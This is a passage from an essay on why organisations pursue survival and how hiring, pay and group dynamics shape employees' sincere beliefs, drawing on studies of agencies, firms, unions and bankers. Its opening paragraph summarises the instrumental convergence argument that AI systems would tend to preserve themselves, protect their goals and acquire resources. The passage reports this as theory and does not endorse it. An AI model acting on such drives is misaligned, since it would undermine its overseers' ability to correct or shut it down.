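A more general argument comes from research on AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into the instrumental convergence thesis, which states that some means make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to make paper clips are both more likely to succeed if they continue to exist and have money. Bostrom lists five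 such means: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Survival can be an instrumental goal, pursued for the sake of an organisation's original purpose, or it can displace that purpose. An organisation that wants to survive only to eradicate polio has no reason to continue once polio is gone, while one whose goal has become survival will look for another disease to work on.

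Each item on Bostrom's list has a counterpart in organisations, though none fits perfectly. Organisations protect themselves with financial reserves and insurance, but a company's directors will often accept a takeover that ends its independence if the shareholders gain enough. Organisations acquire resources, but profitable companies also pay dividends. They improve their thinking by hiring analysts, but Niskanen argued that a bureau with a generous budget has no incentive even to find out its own minimum costs. They invest in better technology, but the kind of officials Merton described resist new routines.

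Of the instrumental goals Bostrom describes, keeping final goals unchanged fits organisations worst. He reasons that an agent will protect its present goals because a future self with other goals wouldn't pursue them. Founders attempt something similar with charters, trust deeds and creeds. But founders retire, and their successors may prefer to change the organisation's purpose rather than let it close. The March of Dimes survived by changing its goal, which is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom's argument would predict.

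These mismatches arise largely because an organisation's parts have goals of their own. Shareholders want their money back and officials like their routines. This is also why organisations need their members' loyalty, which isn't on Bostrom's list. A computer doesn't need loyalty from its processors, because they have no goals of their own.

Some philosophers doubt that the convergence is as broad as Bostrom thinks. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds a bias towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance, and keeping more options open later, but no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list.

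People usually set up organisations for tasks that take years, staff and money, so organisations' goals are far from random. Survival and resources will help with most such tasks, even if they wouldn't help with most conceivable ones. But Gallow's analysis supports only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires, and organisations match that item worst. The stronger reasons to expect organisations to pursue survival and growth therefore come from how officials, managers and markets behave.

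### How long organisations last

Evidence from US government agencies only partly supports the expectation that organisations striving to survive will last. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 agencies that existed in 1923, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. But in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 per cent of the agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had gone by the end of that period.

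Much of the gap probably comes from how the two men counted. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed on two dates, so his figures omit an agency created in 1935 and abolished in 1945, for example. The agencies he started with had also already survived until 1923, while Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Lewis's design is better for judging whether agencies in general are hard to abolish.

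In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group of firms disappeared within roughly ten years, whatever the industry, and old firms were about as likely to disappear as young ones. At that rate, about 7 per cent of the remaining firms disappear each year, and only one in 32 would be left after fifty years. Many of these firms merged or were bought rather than failing, so their staff and factories may have carried on under a new name.

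Organisations can be trying to survive even if many of them fail. Most wild mice die within a year or so, even though they try to avoid it. Similarly, when firms compete for the same customers, some may go under even if all of them fight hard. We can test for a drive to survive by looking at what organisations do when they are threatened, for example whether they give up their stated purpose before they cut staff.

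The figures also limit the claim in other ways. Directors who agree to a merger usually put something above the company's independence, so for many firms survival is at most a means to the owners' profit. The constant death rate is also hard to reconcile with a simple version of Alchian's argument. If competition steadily removed firms with bad habits, older firms should be sturdier and die less often. Perhaps markets change so quickly that habits which helped in one decade are no use in the next. Selection would then have little time to produce anything as slow to form as a loyal workforce.

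### Which beliefs an organisation can use

Whatever the source of these goals, an organisation can pursue them only through its members, who can leave, slacken or talk to journalists. Beliefs affect how much it costs to prevent this. Suppose that a member earns w, could earn u elsewhere, and places a value m, measured in money, on doing this work for this organisation. Ignoring the cost of moving, the member stays as long as:

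w + m ≥ u

An engineer who could earn 60,000 a year elsewhere might work at a nuclear power station for 55,000 because she thinks the work is safe and useful, which is worth 5,000 a year to her. If she comes to believe that the plant is dangerous, the value she places on working there, m, might fall to −10,000, and the station would have to pay her 70,000 to keep her. If 400 engineers like her changed their minds, the station would have to pay an extra 6 million a year.

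So an organisation benefits when its members believe that its purpose matters, that it serves this purpose well and that it does little harm, since each belief raises m. Volunteers are unpaid, so their w is zero and m alone has to outweigh whatever else they could do with their time. When polio declined, the March of Dimes could keep its volunteers only if they thought another cause also deserved their time.

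The more specific goals call for more specific beliefs. An organisation that has achieved its original aim survives more easily if its members think, like Phillips, that the work isn't finished. One that wants to grow must have people who think its work is badly needed. Niskanen expected bureaus to put a lot of effort into promotion, including appeals to a public "need" or a military "requirement" that the country must meet whatever the cost. Officials will make that case more convincingly if they believe it.

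Some of these beliefs also do harm, as when engineers who are sure the plant is safe check its valves less often. Ideally they would be optimistic about the industry and still assume that any valve could fail, but it may be hard to encourage that optimism without making them less careful.

The inequality also implies that favourable beliefs matter less to an organisation whose members have nowhere else to go. When u is very low, as it is for Pettit's workers who would otherwise starve, members will stay even if they think badly of the organisation. If members' beliefs do respond to what an organisation needs, they should be most favourable where pay falls furthest below what members could earn elsewhere. But the same pattern would appear even if nobody's beliefs had changed, because only people who already believed in the work would accept the low pay.

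## How hiring, promotion and departure select beliefs

A workforce can come to share a convenient belief because of who joins, who gets promoted and who leaves, even if nobody persuades them. For example, if low pay attracts only people who already believe in the work, the employees will hold that belief sincerely.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider developed the best-known model of this process in the 1980s. Most of his colleagues explained behaviour at work by an organisation's structure or technology, and he thought they had neglected the people. In his attraction–selection–attrition model, which Jackson and Chung (2008) summarise in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, people are attracted to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations select applicants who resemble the existing staff, and people who do not fit leave. The staff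 become more alike with each round. Schneider expected this to harm organisations eventually, because a staff with a single outlook resists change.

Schneider's reasoning about personality and values also applies to beliefs. Someone who thinks reactors are dangerous is unlikely to apply for a job at a nuclear power station, do well in the interview or stay long.

Evidence for the model is mixed. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared personality tests from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. But a single round of tests can't show whether the managers were already alike when they joined. Jackson, Brett and colleagues came closer to observing the process in a study of 93 top management teams at American banks and financial holding companies. Executives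 who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave, and people promoted from inside resembled the team more than outside recruits did. But the study measured differences in things like age, education and military service, which are poor guides to what a person believes.

Attraction has the weakest support. In the experiment reported in *Do People Make the Place?*, people chose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement, but not in any other need measured. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, studied 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. Their values resembled those of other people looking for similar work. After he allowed for this, their values were no closer to those of the company they had applied to than to anyone else's. Billsberry concluded that people choose a kind of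 work and then apply to companies they know or live near.

If he is right, people who believe in nuclear power become nuclear engineers, and chance largely determines which operator employs them. Their belief suits the industry as a whole, much as astrologers' belief suits their trade, but no single operator has selected for it. Utilities may be an unusual case, though, because few people feel strongly about one water company over another, while a tobacco company or an animal-rights charity probably puts off many qualified applicants.

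### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people disagree about the chance that a product will cause a serious accident. Their estimates are lognormal (a bell curve when plotted on a logarithmic scale), with a median of 10 per cent and a log standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of people put the risk between 4 and 27 per cent. Only people who put it below 5 per cent will take a job with the manufacturer.

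Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the share of people who would take the job is:

Φ(ln 5 − ln 10) = Φ(−0.69) ≈ 24%

Their average estimate of the risk is:

10% × e^0.5 × Φ(−1.69) / Φ(−0.69) ≈ 3%

The average estimate of the product's risk across the whole population is about 16 per cent, because a minority are very worried. The staff's average is less than a fifth of that, although nobody has tried to influence them.

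Now suppose that the most worried quarter of the staff, those who put the risk above about 4 per cent, leave in the first year. The average estimate among those who stay falls from 3.1 to 2.6 per cent. If the most worried quarter of the remainder leave the next year, it falls to 2.2 per cent. How long this continues depends on why people leave. If they leave because the risk is more than they can accept, the departures stop once everyone who remains can accept it. If they leave because their colleagues find them alarmist, the departures can continue, because after each one somebody else becomes the most worried member of staff.

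The filter also hides bad news. Suppose an accident elsewhere doubles everyone's estimate, raising the median to 20 per cent, and the manufacturer hires a new staff by the same rule. Their average estimate would be 3.4 per cent, barely higher than before. The cut-off largely determines what the staff think, so their estimates are a poor guide to how worried the public is. The manufacturer would notice the change mainly when recruiting, because only 8 per cent of people would now take the job.

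Higher pay would weaken the filter. If the manufacturer paid enough to attract everyone who put the risk below 10 per cent, half the population would be willing to work there, and their average estimate of the risk would be about 5 per cent.

A belief can therefore be common in an organisation because it is useful there, even though no individual holds it for that reason. For example, engineers who think a manufacturer's product is safe are willing to work for less, which benefits the manufacturer and also leads them to take jobs there. Each engineer may have formed the belief years earlier, from a textbook or from a parent who worked in the industry.

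### Telling the routes apart

A survey of current employees would show the same agreement in beliefs however they had been selected. To find out how the selection worked, researchers need records of people who applied, were turned down or left.

In explicit screening, an employer checks what applicants believe and rejects those with unwanted beliefs. Researchers can detect this by showing employers applications that are identical except for a sign of the applicant's beliefs. If employers are screening, they should show less interest in applications that signal an unwanted belief, even before meeting the applicant.

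Selection for "cultural fit" is harder to see, because nobody asks about the belief. Interviewers choose people they would enjoy working with, who tend to agree with them. Matched paper applications might therefore do equally well, while a gap appears only at the interview and varies with the interviewer. A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay that uses a hiring example much like the one above to discuss AI companies, noted that this kind of explanation is hard to test. Whenever a study finds no selection, someone can reply that the real mechanism is more indirect. Anyone who claims that cultural fit is at work therefore needs to say in advance which interviews should show the gap.

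Self-selection happens when sceptics don't apply or turn down offers, so an employer's decisions would not reveal it. It would appear instead as a difference in beliefs between people who join and equally qualified people who don't. It may also affect pay. If people like working with those who share their views, they should accept somewhat lower pay to do so, and staff who agree with the organisation should earn less than colleagues who don't.

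Promotion can make senior managers more alike in their beliefs while junior staff still hold a range of views. Comparing the two groups isn't enough to show that promotion is the cause, because people may adopt their superiors' opinions as they rise. Researchers would need to record what people believed when they were hired, then track who was promoted. They could use the same records to test whether sceptics leave sooner.

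### Party members in Brazilian firms

Brazil keeps unusually good records of who belongs to a political party. *Politics at Work* (Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso, 2022) linked these records to jobs and company ownership across the country's formal private sector from 2002 to 2019. About 8 per cent of workers and 11 per cent of owners belonged to a party. The economists compared possible pairings of workers and firms in the same municipality and industry to see which had led to a job. They adjusted for shared gender, race, age and education, and found that a party member was 41 to 75 per cent more likely, depending on the year, to work for an owner from their own party than for one from a different party. Sharing the owner's gender raised the chance by 15 to 31 per cent, and sharing the owner's race raised it by about 3 per cent.

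Sorting by party happened in hiring, retention and promotion. Among new hires alone, the advantage of belonging to the owner's party was 32 to 59 per cent. Members of the owner's party also stayed about 10 per cent longer than members of other parties hired in the same place and year. Among white-collar workers who joined the same firm in the same year, about 3.2 per cent of those who shared the owner's party became managers, compared with about 2.6 per cent of those with no party and a slightly smaller share of those in rival parties.

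Acquaintance explains some of this, since people often hire through friends and friends often share their politics. To see whether politics also mattered in itself, Colonnelli and colleagues studied more than 14,000 firms whose owners had switched parties. Hiring from the new party jumped in the year of the switch and stayed high for the next four years, compared with local firms whose owners had stayed in the old party. Acquaintance alone probably doesn't explain the jump, because switching parties doesn't instantly give an owner new friends. Nor was the jump caused by existing staff following the owner into the new party, because the economists recorded each worker's party at the time of hiring.

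They also ran an experiment with 150 owners who were hiring. Each owner rated twenty invented résumés, knowing that a job platform would use the ratings to send them real candidates. A few résumés contained a political clue, such as work on a party's campaign. Owners rated candidates from their own party about 7 per cent higher than candidates from the other side of politics. Only 11 per cent of the owners invited took part, so the size of the effect may be different for owners in general.

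Workers' own choice of employer seems to have mattered much less. Members of the owner's party earned 3.8 per cent more than colleagues who belonged to no party, whereas people drawn to a firm by its political atmosphere should have been willing to accept lower pay.

Employers filter people by opinion on a large scale, but it is less clear that the firms gained anything. Employees who belonged to the owner's party were less likely to have the education their job normally required. Firms that employed more of them grew more slowly than similar firms, though Colonnelli and colleagues call the evidence on growth only suggestive. In firms where a human-resources manager belonged to a different party from the owner, the manager's party affected hiring nearly as much as the owner's did. One would expect this if people hire others like themselves, and it is hard to explain as the firm pursuing its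 own goal.

The effect was also more than six times as strong in firms with up to ten workers as in firms with more than fifty. The typical Brazilian firm in the data had three workers and one owner, so saying that the firm prefers members of its party just means that the owner does. This kind of sorting was weakest in the big organisations that philosophers usually treat as agents.

### White workers who join unions

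The Brazilian data follow people who already belonged to a political party. To separate selection from a change of mind, researchers need to question the same people before and after they join an organisation.

American union leaders have to win votes among workers of several races, so it helps them if white members don't resent Black colleagues. In *Labor Unions and White Racial Politics*, Frymer and Grumbach measured racial resentment by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as that Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they only tried harder. In a survey with more than 60,000 white respondents, union members scored about 5 to 6 per cent of the scale lower than non-members. Selection could explain that gap if less resentful people tend to take unionised jobs, such as teaching.

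Frymer and Grumbach then used two surveys that had questioned the same people repeatedly, one in 2012 and 2016 and the other in 2010, 2012 and 2014. White respondents who joined a union between rounds became less resentful, relative to others, by 4 to 5 per cent of the scale in the first survey and about 5 per cent in the second. This change is nearly as large as the gap between members and non-members, so selection can explain little of that gap. Respondents who left a union showed almost no change, so the effect of membership seems to have lasted at least a few years.

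Nobody assigned these people to unions at random. Someone whose views were already softening might have been more likely to take a union job, and new colleagues, rather than the union, might have changed people's views. Several checks make these explanations less likely. If self-selection explained the effect, it should have been larger in states with right-to-work laws, where workers can more easily decline to join, but it was nearly the same there as elsewhere. Military service also mixes people of different races, yet the survey data gave little sign that it reduced resentment. Union members' views on abortion, in which unions have no comparable stake, did not consistently differ from other people's. *Unions Can Help White Workers Become More Racially Tolerant*, a later chapter by the same researchers, argues that the effect depends on unions actively promoting diversity to their members.

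The change is modest, about a sixth of the typical spread among white respondents. But persuasion may matter more in unions than in most organisations, because unions have so little control over who joins. Most new members join a union that already exists at their new workplace, and stewards typically try to recruit everyone there. An employer that can turn applicants away has less need to persuade the people it hires.

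### When the people who agree know most

Sorting also puts people where their knowledge is useful. Someone who has studied reactors for ten years and concluded that they are safe is more likely to work at one than someone who has read a single newspaper article. The staff of a nuclear power station may therefore agree that it is safe because the station has hired people who understand it.

Suppose, in the hiring example, that one person in five has studied the product closely, and that their estimates cluster tightly around the true risk, with a log standard deviation of 0.3. Everyone else's estimates are as scattered as before. If the true risk is 3 per cent, nearly all the well-informed people would take the job, and they would make up about half the staff. If it is 20 per cent, almost none of them would, and the staff would consist almost entirely of people who knew little about the product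 and happened to be optimistic. The average estimate among the staff would be about 3 per cent in both cases.

The staff's agreement is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though it is no evidence of error. An outsider would learn more from well-informed people who don't work there, especially any who turned down an offer or resigned. The university toxicologists that Mertz and colleagues surveyed are close to such a group, but universities select for beliefs too, because a toxicologist who is worried about chemicals may prefer studying them to helping a company sell them.

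How far the objection holds for an organisation depends on what its filter selects for. Billsberry's applicants sorted themselves by kind of work, which probably also selects for skill. The Brazilian owners favoured people who shared their politics but were slightly less qualified, so expertise explains little of the agreement in their firms.

Even well-informed staff may miss more once the last doubters leave. Jackson and Chung report that more diverse workforces tend to have more conflict and higher turnover, but that studies also link diversity to greater innovation and better strategic decisions. Most of that research concerns age, sex, ethnicity and professional background rather than opinions about risk. If the findings also apply to opinions about risk, a manager would see the benefit of a doubter's departure at once, in quieter meetings, but might not see the harm until the staff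 had missed something the doubter would have caught.

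## How pay and shared stakes bend sincere belief

After losing the 1934 election for governor of California, the novelist Upton Sinclair wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. He may have meant that such a man only pretends not to understand, but the salary might also change what the man actually believes. Economists call this a motivated belief, one that a person holds sincerely but that is shaped partly by what they gain from holding it. If pay can have this effect, even people hired without regard to their views may come to believe what suits the organisation.

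People can't decide to believe something because it pays, but they do decide, often without noticing, how long to dwell on an unwelcome number, whom to ask about it and whether to double-check a result they like. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites two experiments in which researchers gave people several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked on an IQ test and paid them for accurate estimates of their rank. People adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and came closer to the correct adjustment after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so that a low rank did not reflect a person's ability.

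### Learning to feel safe

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens applied this idea to dangerous work in "The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance" (1982). Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when what they have done clashes with what they believe. According to FEE, a free-market think tank, the paper argues that workers take a hazardous job because it pays more, then persuade themselves that it isn't hazardous, and so don't buy the safety equipment available to them.

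A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this could make sense for the worker. Suppose he faces a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost him 100,000, so his expected loss is 1,000. Protective gear that removes the risk costs 600 a year, so he ought to buy it. But fear is unpleasant too. Believing the true figure of 1 per cent is as bad for him as losing 1,200 a year, and believing half that figure is half as bad. He will buy the gear and bother to wear it only while he puts the risk at 0.6 per cent or more, because below that it doesn't seem worth 600. His two best options are:

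- Stay just worried enough to wear the gear, which costs 600 for the gear and 720 in worry, or 1,320 in total.
- Believe that the job is safe and go without the gear, which costs nothing in worry but leaves the expected loss of 1,000.

The second option is cheaper, so the worker does better on average by believing something false. He would do better still if the law required his employer to provide the gear and deduct 600 a year from his wages, because he could then feel safe and be safe. This is why *Cognitive Dissonance* (Amaldoss and Wang, 2018) lists the regulation of hazardous industries among the questions the theory can help answer.

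The employer also benefits, because it no longer has to pay the worker extra for the danger. It still has to pay new recruits extra, since they haven't yet had a reason to talk themselves out of their fear. On this account, unlike one based on selection, workers' beliefs should change after they take the job.

Workers in dangerous industries seem to recognise at least some of the danger. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (Viscusi and O'Connor, 1984) cites earlier findings that workers in riskier industries perceive more risk, and that those who perceive it receive more compensation. These findings rule out the extreme case in which everyone believes their job is perfectly safe, but workers could still underestimate the danger. If every worker believed the risk was half its true level, those in the riskiest industries would still perceive the most risk.

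Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, used a May 2020 survey of American employees who were on furlough or working from home and had no choice but to go back. The closer their return date, the more optimistic they were about the risk of catching COVID-19 at work, and the less optimistic they were about the risk at home. Hearing more about their employer's precautions might explain the optimism about work, but it wouldn't explain the difference in how they saw the risk at home. A wish to feel better about going back would explain both. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*, but their return dates were not randomly assigned.

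The most famous experiment on dissonance suggests that higher pay produces weaker belief. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell someone else that a boring task they had just done was enjoyable. According to a review of such experiments in *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), people who got 20 dollars rated the task 0.4 points more interesting than a control group did, on a scale from −5 to 5, while those who got 1 dollar rated it 1.8 points more interesting. The usual explanation is that 20 dollars was reason enough to lie, whereas people paid 1 dollar needed another reason, so they came to think the task wasn't so bad. Each comparison involved only 40 people, and nobody had a financial reason to answer honestly. But if the explanation is right, very well-paid employees can remain cynical more easily than underpaid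 ones, because only they can tell themselves that they do it for the money.

### When denial is catching

Akerlof and Dickens's worker deceives himself alone. Roland Bénabou's model asks when one person's self-deception makes colleagues more inclined to deceive themselves too. It starts with a group working on a joint project, and proceeds in steps:

1. Everyone sees the same news about the project, which is good with probability q and bad otherwise. After good news the project is worth θH, and after bad news it is worth θL, which is lower.
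2. Each member who sees bad news either faces it or denies it. Denial has a mental cost, m, and the member later remembers the news as good.
3. Each member decides whether to carry on with the project, which takes effort costing c. Those who remember good news carry on, and those who remember bad news stop.
4. In the meantime members enjoy or dread the result they expect. Each unit of expected gain or loss brings s units of pleasure or dread.
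5. The project ends and everyone gets their payoff.

The payoff to each member is:

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

Here θ is the value of the project, e is 1 if the member carried on and 0 if not, and ē is the share of colleagues who carried on. A share α of a member's result depends on their own choice, and the rest depends on their colleagues' choices. Everyone sees the same news, so members can't learn anything by watching each other. If denial spreads in this model, it isn't because people take their colleagues' confidence as evidence.

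Suppose the group is a bank's mortgage team, and the news is about house prices. The following numbers are invented. There is a 90 per cent chance of good news, after which continuing to lend is worth 100. After bad news it is worth −50. A fifth of each member's result depends on their own lending and four-fifths on their colleagues' lending. Effort costs 10, denial costs 2, and s is 0.2. If bad news arrives, a member's total payoff, including feelings, is:

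| | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Member faces the news | 0 | −48 |
| Member denies it | −2 | −45 |

If colleagues face the news, the member does best to face it too. If they deny it, the member does best to deny it.

In both columns, a member who denies the news loses 22 in practical terms: 10 for the effort, 2 for suppressing the news and 10 for his own share of the damage. The comfort he gets from denial depends on his colleagues. If they face the news, they stop lending, and a member who also faces it has nothing to dread. Denial would bring him 20 units of pleasant anticipation, which is less than the 22 he would lose. If they deny the news, they keep lending, and he will lose 40 because of them whatever he does. Facing that brings 8 units of dread. Denial replaces the dread with 17 units of hope, an improvement of 25, which is more than the 22 he loses.

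Hope brings only 17 units in the second case because people who habitually deny bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. Such a member remembers no bad news, but he knows he would have forgotten any, so he still allows a 10 per cent chance that the project is bad.

So denial becomes more attractive as more colleagues adopt it if θL is negative, meaning that colleagues who carry on after bad news do harm. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. For the effect to be strong enough that the same group could settle into either shared realism or shared denial, a second condition must hold:

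(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the loss a member suffers from colleagues' denial, which is 0.8 × 50 = 40 in the example. The left-hand side is the amount self-doubt takes away from a denier's hopes, which is 0.1 × 150 = 15. Multiplying both by s converts them into feelings, so denial spares the member 8 units of dread and takes away 3 units of hope. With these numbers, the condition holds when colleagues determine more than 30 per cent of a member's result. People whose results depend mainly on their own work have less reason to share their colleagues' illusions.

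The mortgage team would be much better off facing the news together, since each member would get 0 instead of −45. But a member who faces it alone gets −48. The model doesn't determine whether a group will face the news or deny it, and in this example both outcomes are possible only if s is between about 0.18 and 0.22. If s were lower, meaning that feelings mattered less, everyone would face the news, and if it were higher, everyone would deny it.

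In a hierarchy, beliefs mostly spread downwards. A worker may lose his job if the manager ignores bad news, while the manager loses little if one worker does. The worker therefore has more reason to share the manager's denial than the manager has to share the worker's.

The model is hard to reconcile with the idea that members' beliefs come to suit their organisation. If θL is positive, carrying on after bad news still helps everyone. Bénabou's examples include ordinary mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession, and morale in a sports team. A colleague's unfounded optimism is then useful to the group, but it also makes the bad news less bad for everyone else, so they have less need to deny it. Such optimism spreads only when θL is negative, which is when it harms the group. Bénabou finds that habitual denial then always leaves the group worse off on average across good and bad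 times. An organisation with goals of its own would try to prevent this denial, for instance by protecting people who bring bad news.

Bénabou cites employees' savings as evidence that people at failed firms had believed in those firms. Enron's employees had on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in the company's own stock, and most never moved their money out, although they could have at nearly any point. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30 per cent of the stock until the last day. Someone who privately expected a collapse would have sold, but people also hold their employer's shares out of inertia or loyalty. Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied motivated belief across a whole firm.

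### Taking a side

Experimenters can rule out selection by deciding at random which side people will be on.

George Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) had 160 people take opposite sides in an imaginary lawsuit and asked them what settlement would be fair and what a judge would award. On average, the plaintiff's side named a fair settlement about $17,700 higher than the defendant's side did, and predicted an award about $14,500 higher. Schwardmann and colleagues put these gaps at roughly 1.1 and 0.8 standard deviations. The participants had no financial reason to be accurate, so some may have been taking a bargaining position.

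Linda Babcock, Loewenstein and others (1995) ran a similar experiment with 94 people but did pay for accuracy, so exaggerating would have cost participants money. They also varied when people learned which side they were on. Pairs who knew before reading the case disagreed much more than pairs who found out afterwards. This suggests that people read evidence differently when they already know what they hope to find. A new employee who learns about a company's products after joining is in much the same position.

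The payment in an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017), which Schwardmann and colleagues also review, is closer to a salary. Some of the 99 participants earned a commission for recommending a particular asset to someone else. When they later chose for themselves, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to buy that asset than people who had earned no commission. This suggests that they had come to believe in the asset and were not recommending it only for the money.

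Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether skilled people in a natural setting would show the same bias by surveying 473 debaters from 58 countries before and after debates at four international competitions. Organisers assign teams at random to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. One motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters had to estimate the probability that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. If true, this would have helped the side proposing the motion. More accurate estimates gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize.

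Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs about such facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, those proposing the motion rated statements that favoured it as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than those opposing it did. They were also 6 points more confident that proposing teams would win in the other rooms. That question excluded the debater's own room, so confidence in their own ability can't explain the difference.

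The two sides still disagreed after an hour of debate. The gap in their factual beliefs had narrowed to about 5 points, but the gap in their confidence had widened to about 8. The debaters had listened to each other, since they now credited the other side with more arguments than before.

Part of the explanation is that debaters spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side, then did not allow for how one-sided their search had been. On this account, people can mislead themselves without wanting to. A press officer who spends every working day collecting reasons why a plant is safe will have more of those reasons in mind than reasons for concern, even if she has no feelings about the matter.

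People are also more persuasive when they believe their own case. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose existing beliefs matched their assigned side. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on a test. Learning this made them more confident that they had done well, even when they were betting their own money on it. The experimenters also raised some people's confidence directly, which made them more persuasive. So a belief's usefulness can help to produce it, as the origin claim requires, but here the belief is useful to the person who holds it. An employer benefits only if it rewards people for persuading others.

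### The bankers' own houses

Before the crash of 2008, banks packaged mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later suspected that the bankers had sold these securities knowing the housing market was about to collapse. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at how the bankers bought and sold their own homes. A trader may have to keep praising mortgages at work, but buying a second home is his own choice, so it is better evidence of what he believes.

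"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property dealings of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, drawn from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. It compared them with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't work in real estate. The analysts were a particularly useful comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned well during the boom.

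The managers increased their exposure to housing between 2004 and 2006, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. If they had seen the crash coming, they would be expected to have sold homes in those years, or at least avoided buying more. Over the whole decade they did significantly worse on their homes than either comparison group. Managers on the selling side of the business did particularly badly, as did those at firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis. Between 2007 and 2009 these managers also sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

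The cynical explanation fits the property records badly. A few managers may have protected themselves in ways those records don't show, such as betting against the shares of homebuilders, but Cheng and colleagues point out that betting against house prices was notoriously difficult. Their study is also about expensive family homes, so it can't show what the managers thought of loans to poor borrowers.

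The purchases show that the managers' optimism was sincere, but they don't show that pay caused it. Cheng and colleagues accept that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble. People who already trusted the housing market may also have been more likely to go into mortgage securities.

Two further findings make an innocent mistake somewhat less likely. In a 2012 draft of the study, Cheng and colleagues reported that real estate lawyers did better on their own homes than the securities managers did. So at least one group close to the market judged it better, although these lawyers also earned money from the housing boom. Bénabou cites research on the banks' own analysts, who understood fairly well how the securities would perform if house prices fell, but treated a fall as very unlikely even after prices had started to drop nationwide. The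 probability of a fall was a matter of judgment, which leaves more room for hope than a calculation does.

### When being wrong is expensive

Taking a side has real but mostly modest effects on belief. Schwardmann and colleagues found shifts of about a quarter of a standard deviation in factual beliefs and confidence, and calculate that their effects are about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. They suspect that laboratory effects look larger because journals prefer striking results and researchers pick topics on which people are easily swayed. Of the studies in their review, they know of only one that has been replicated exactly, the lawsuit experiment by Babcock and others, and the replication found an effect about half the original size. A gap of 7 percentage points between two sides could mean that one has moved from 50 per cent to about 53 and the other to about 47,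 which wouldn't make someone who fears reactors trust them. But the debaters had only 15 minutes to persuade themselves, while employees have years, and none of these experiments can show whether the effect builds up over that time.

Schwardmann and colleagues also tested whether a larger prize for accuracy would make debaters more careful. In two of the competitions, they varied the prize between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize had no detectable effect on the bias in factual beliefs, and any reduction in overconfidence was too small to be statistically significant.

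This test is weaker than it sounds, because the payment rule gives debaters little reason to report their true estimates. A debater who reports a probability that differs from her true estimate by d lowers her chance of winning the prize by d². If she thinks a statement is 50 per cent likely and reports 57 per cent, her chance falls by 0.07², or about half a percentage point. Her expected loss is about 25 cents if the prize is 50 euros and about 2 cents if it is 5 euros.

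The stakes at work can be far higher. Suppose the true risk of an accident in the dangerous job example is 2 per cent instead of 1. Believing that the job is safe now costs the worker an expected 2,000 a year, while staying worried enough to wear the gear still costs 1,320, so he is better off staying worried. Motivated belief should therefore be weakest where the believer bears the consequences of mistakes, and strongest where somebody else does or where the mistake is never discovered.

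But being paid to be right doesn't always remove the bias. Fund managers are paid to judge investments accurately, yet in a study that Bénabou cites, they traded more boldly after a good year and no more cautiously after a bad one. Their performance tended to be worse after the good years.

Some companies have tried paying employees for accurate forecasts. In a corporate prediction market, staff trade contracts that pay out if something happens, such as a product launching on time, so the price of a contract serves as a forecast. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015) that markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company forecast better than the companies' own experts. The markets' most notable flaw was that Google's employees were too optimistic about Google. Errors of this kind generally shrank over time, and the more experienced traders bet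 against them.

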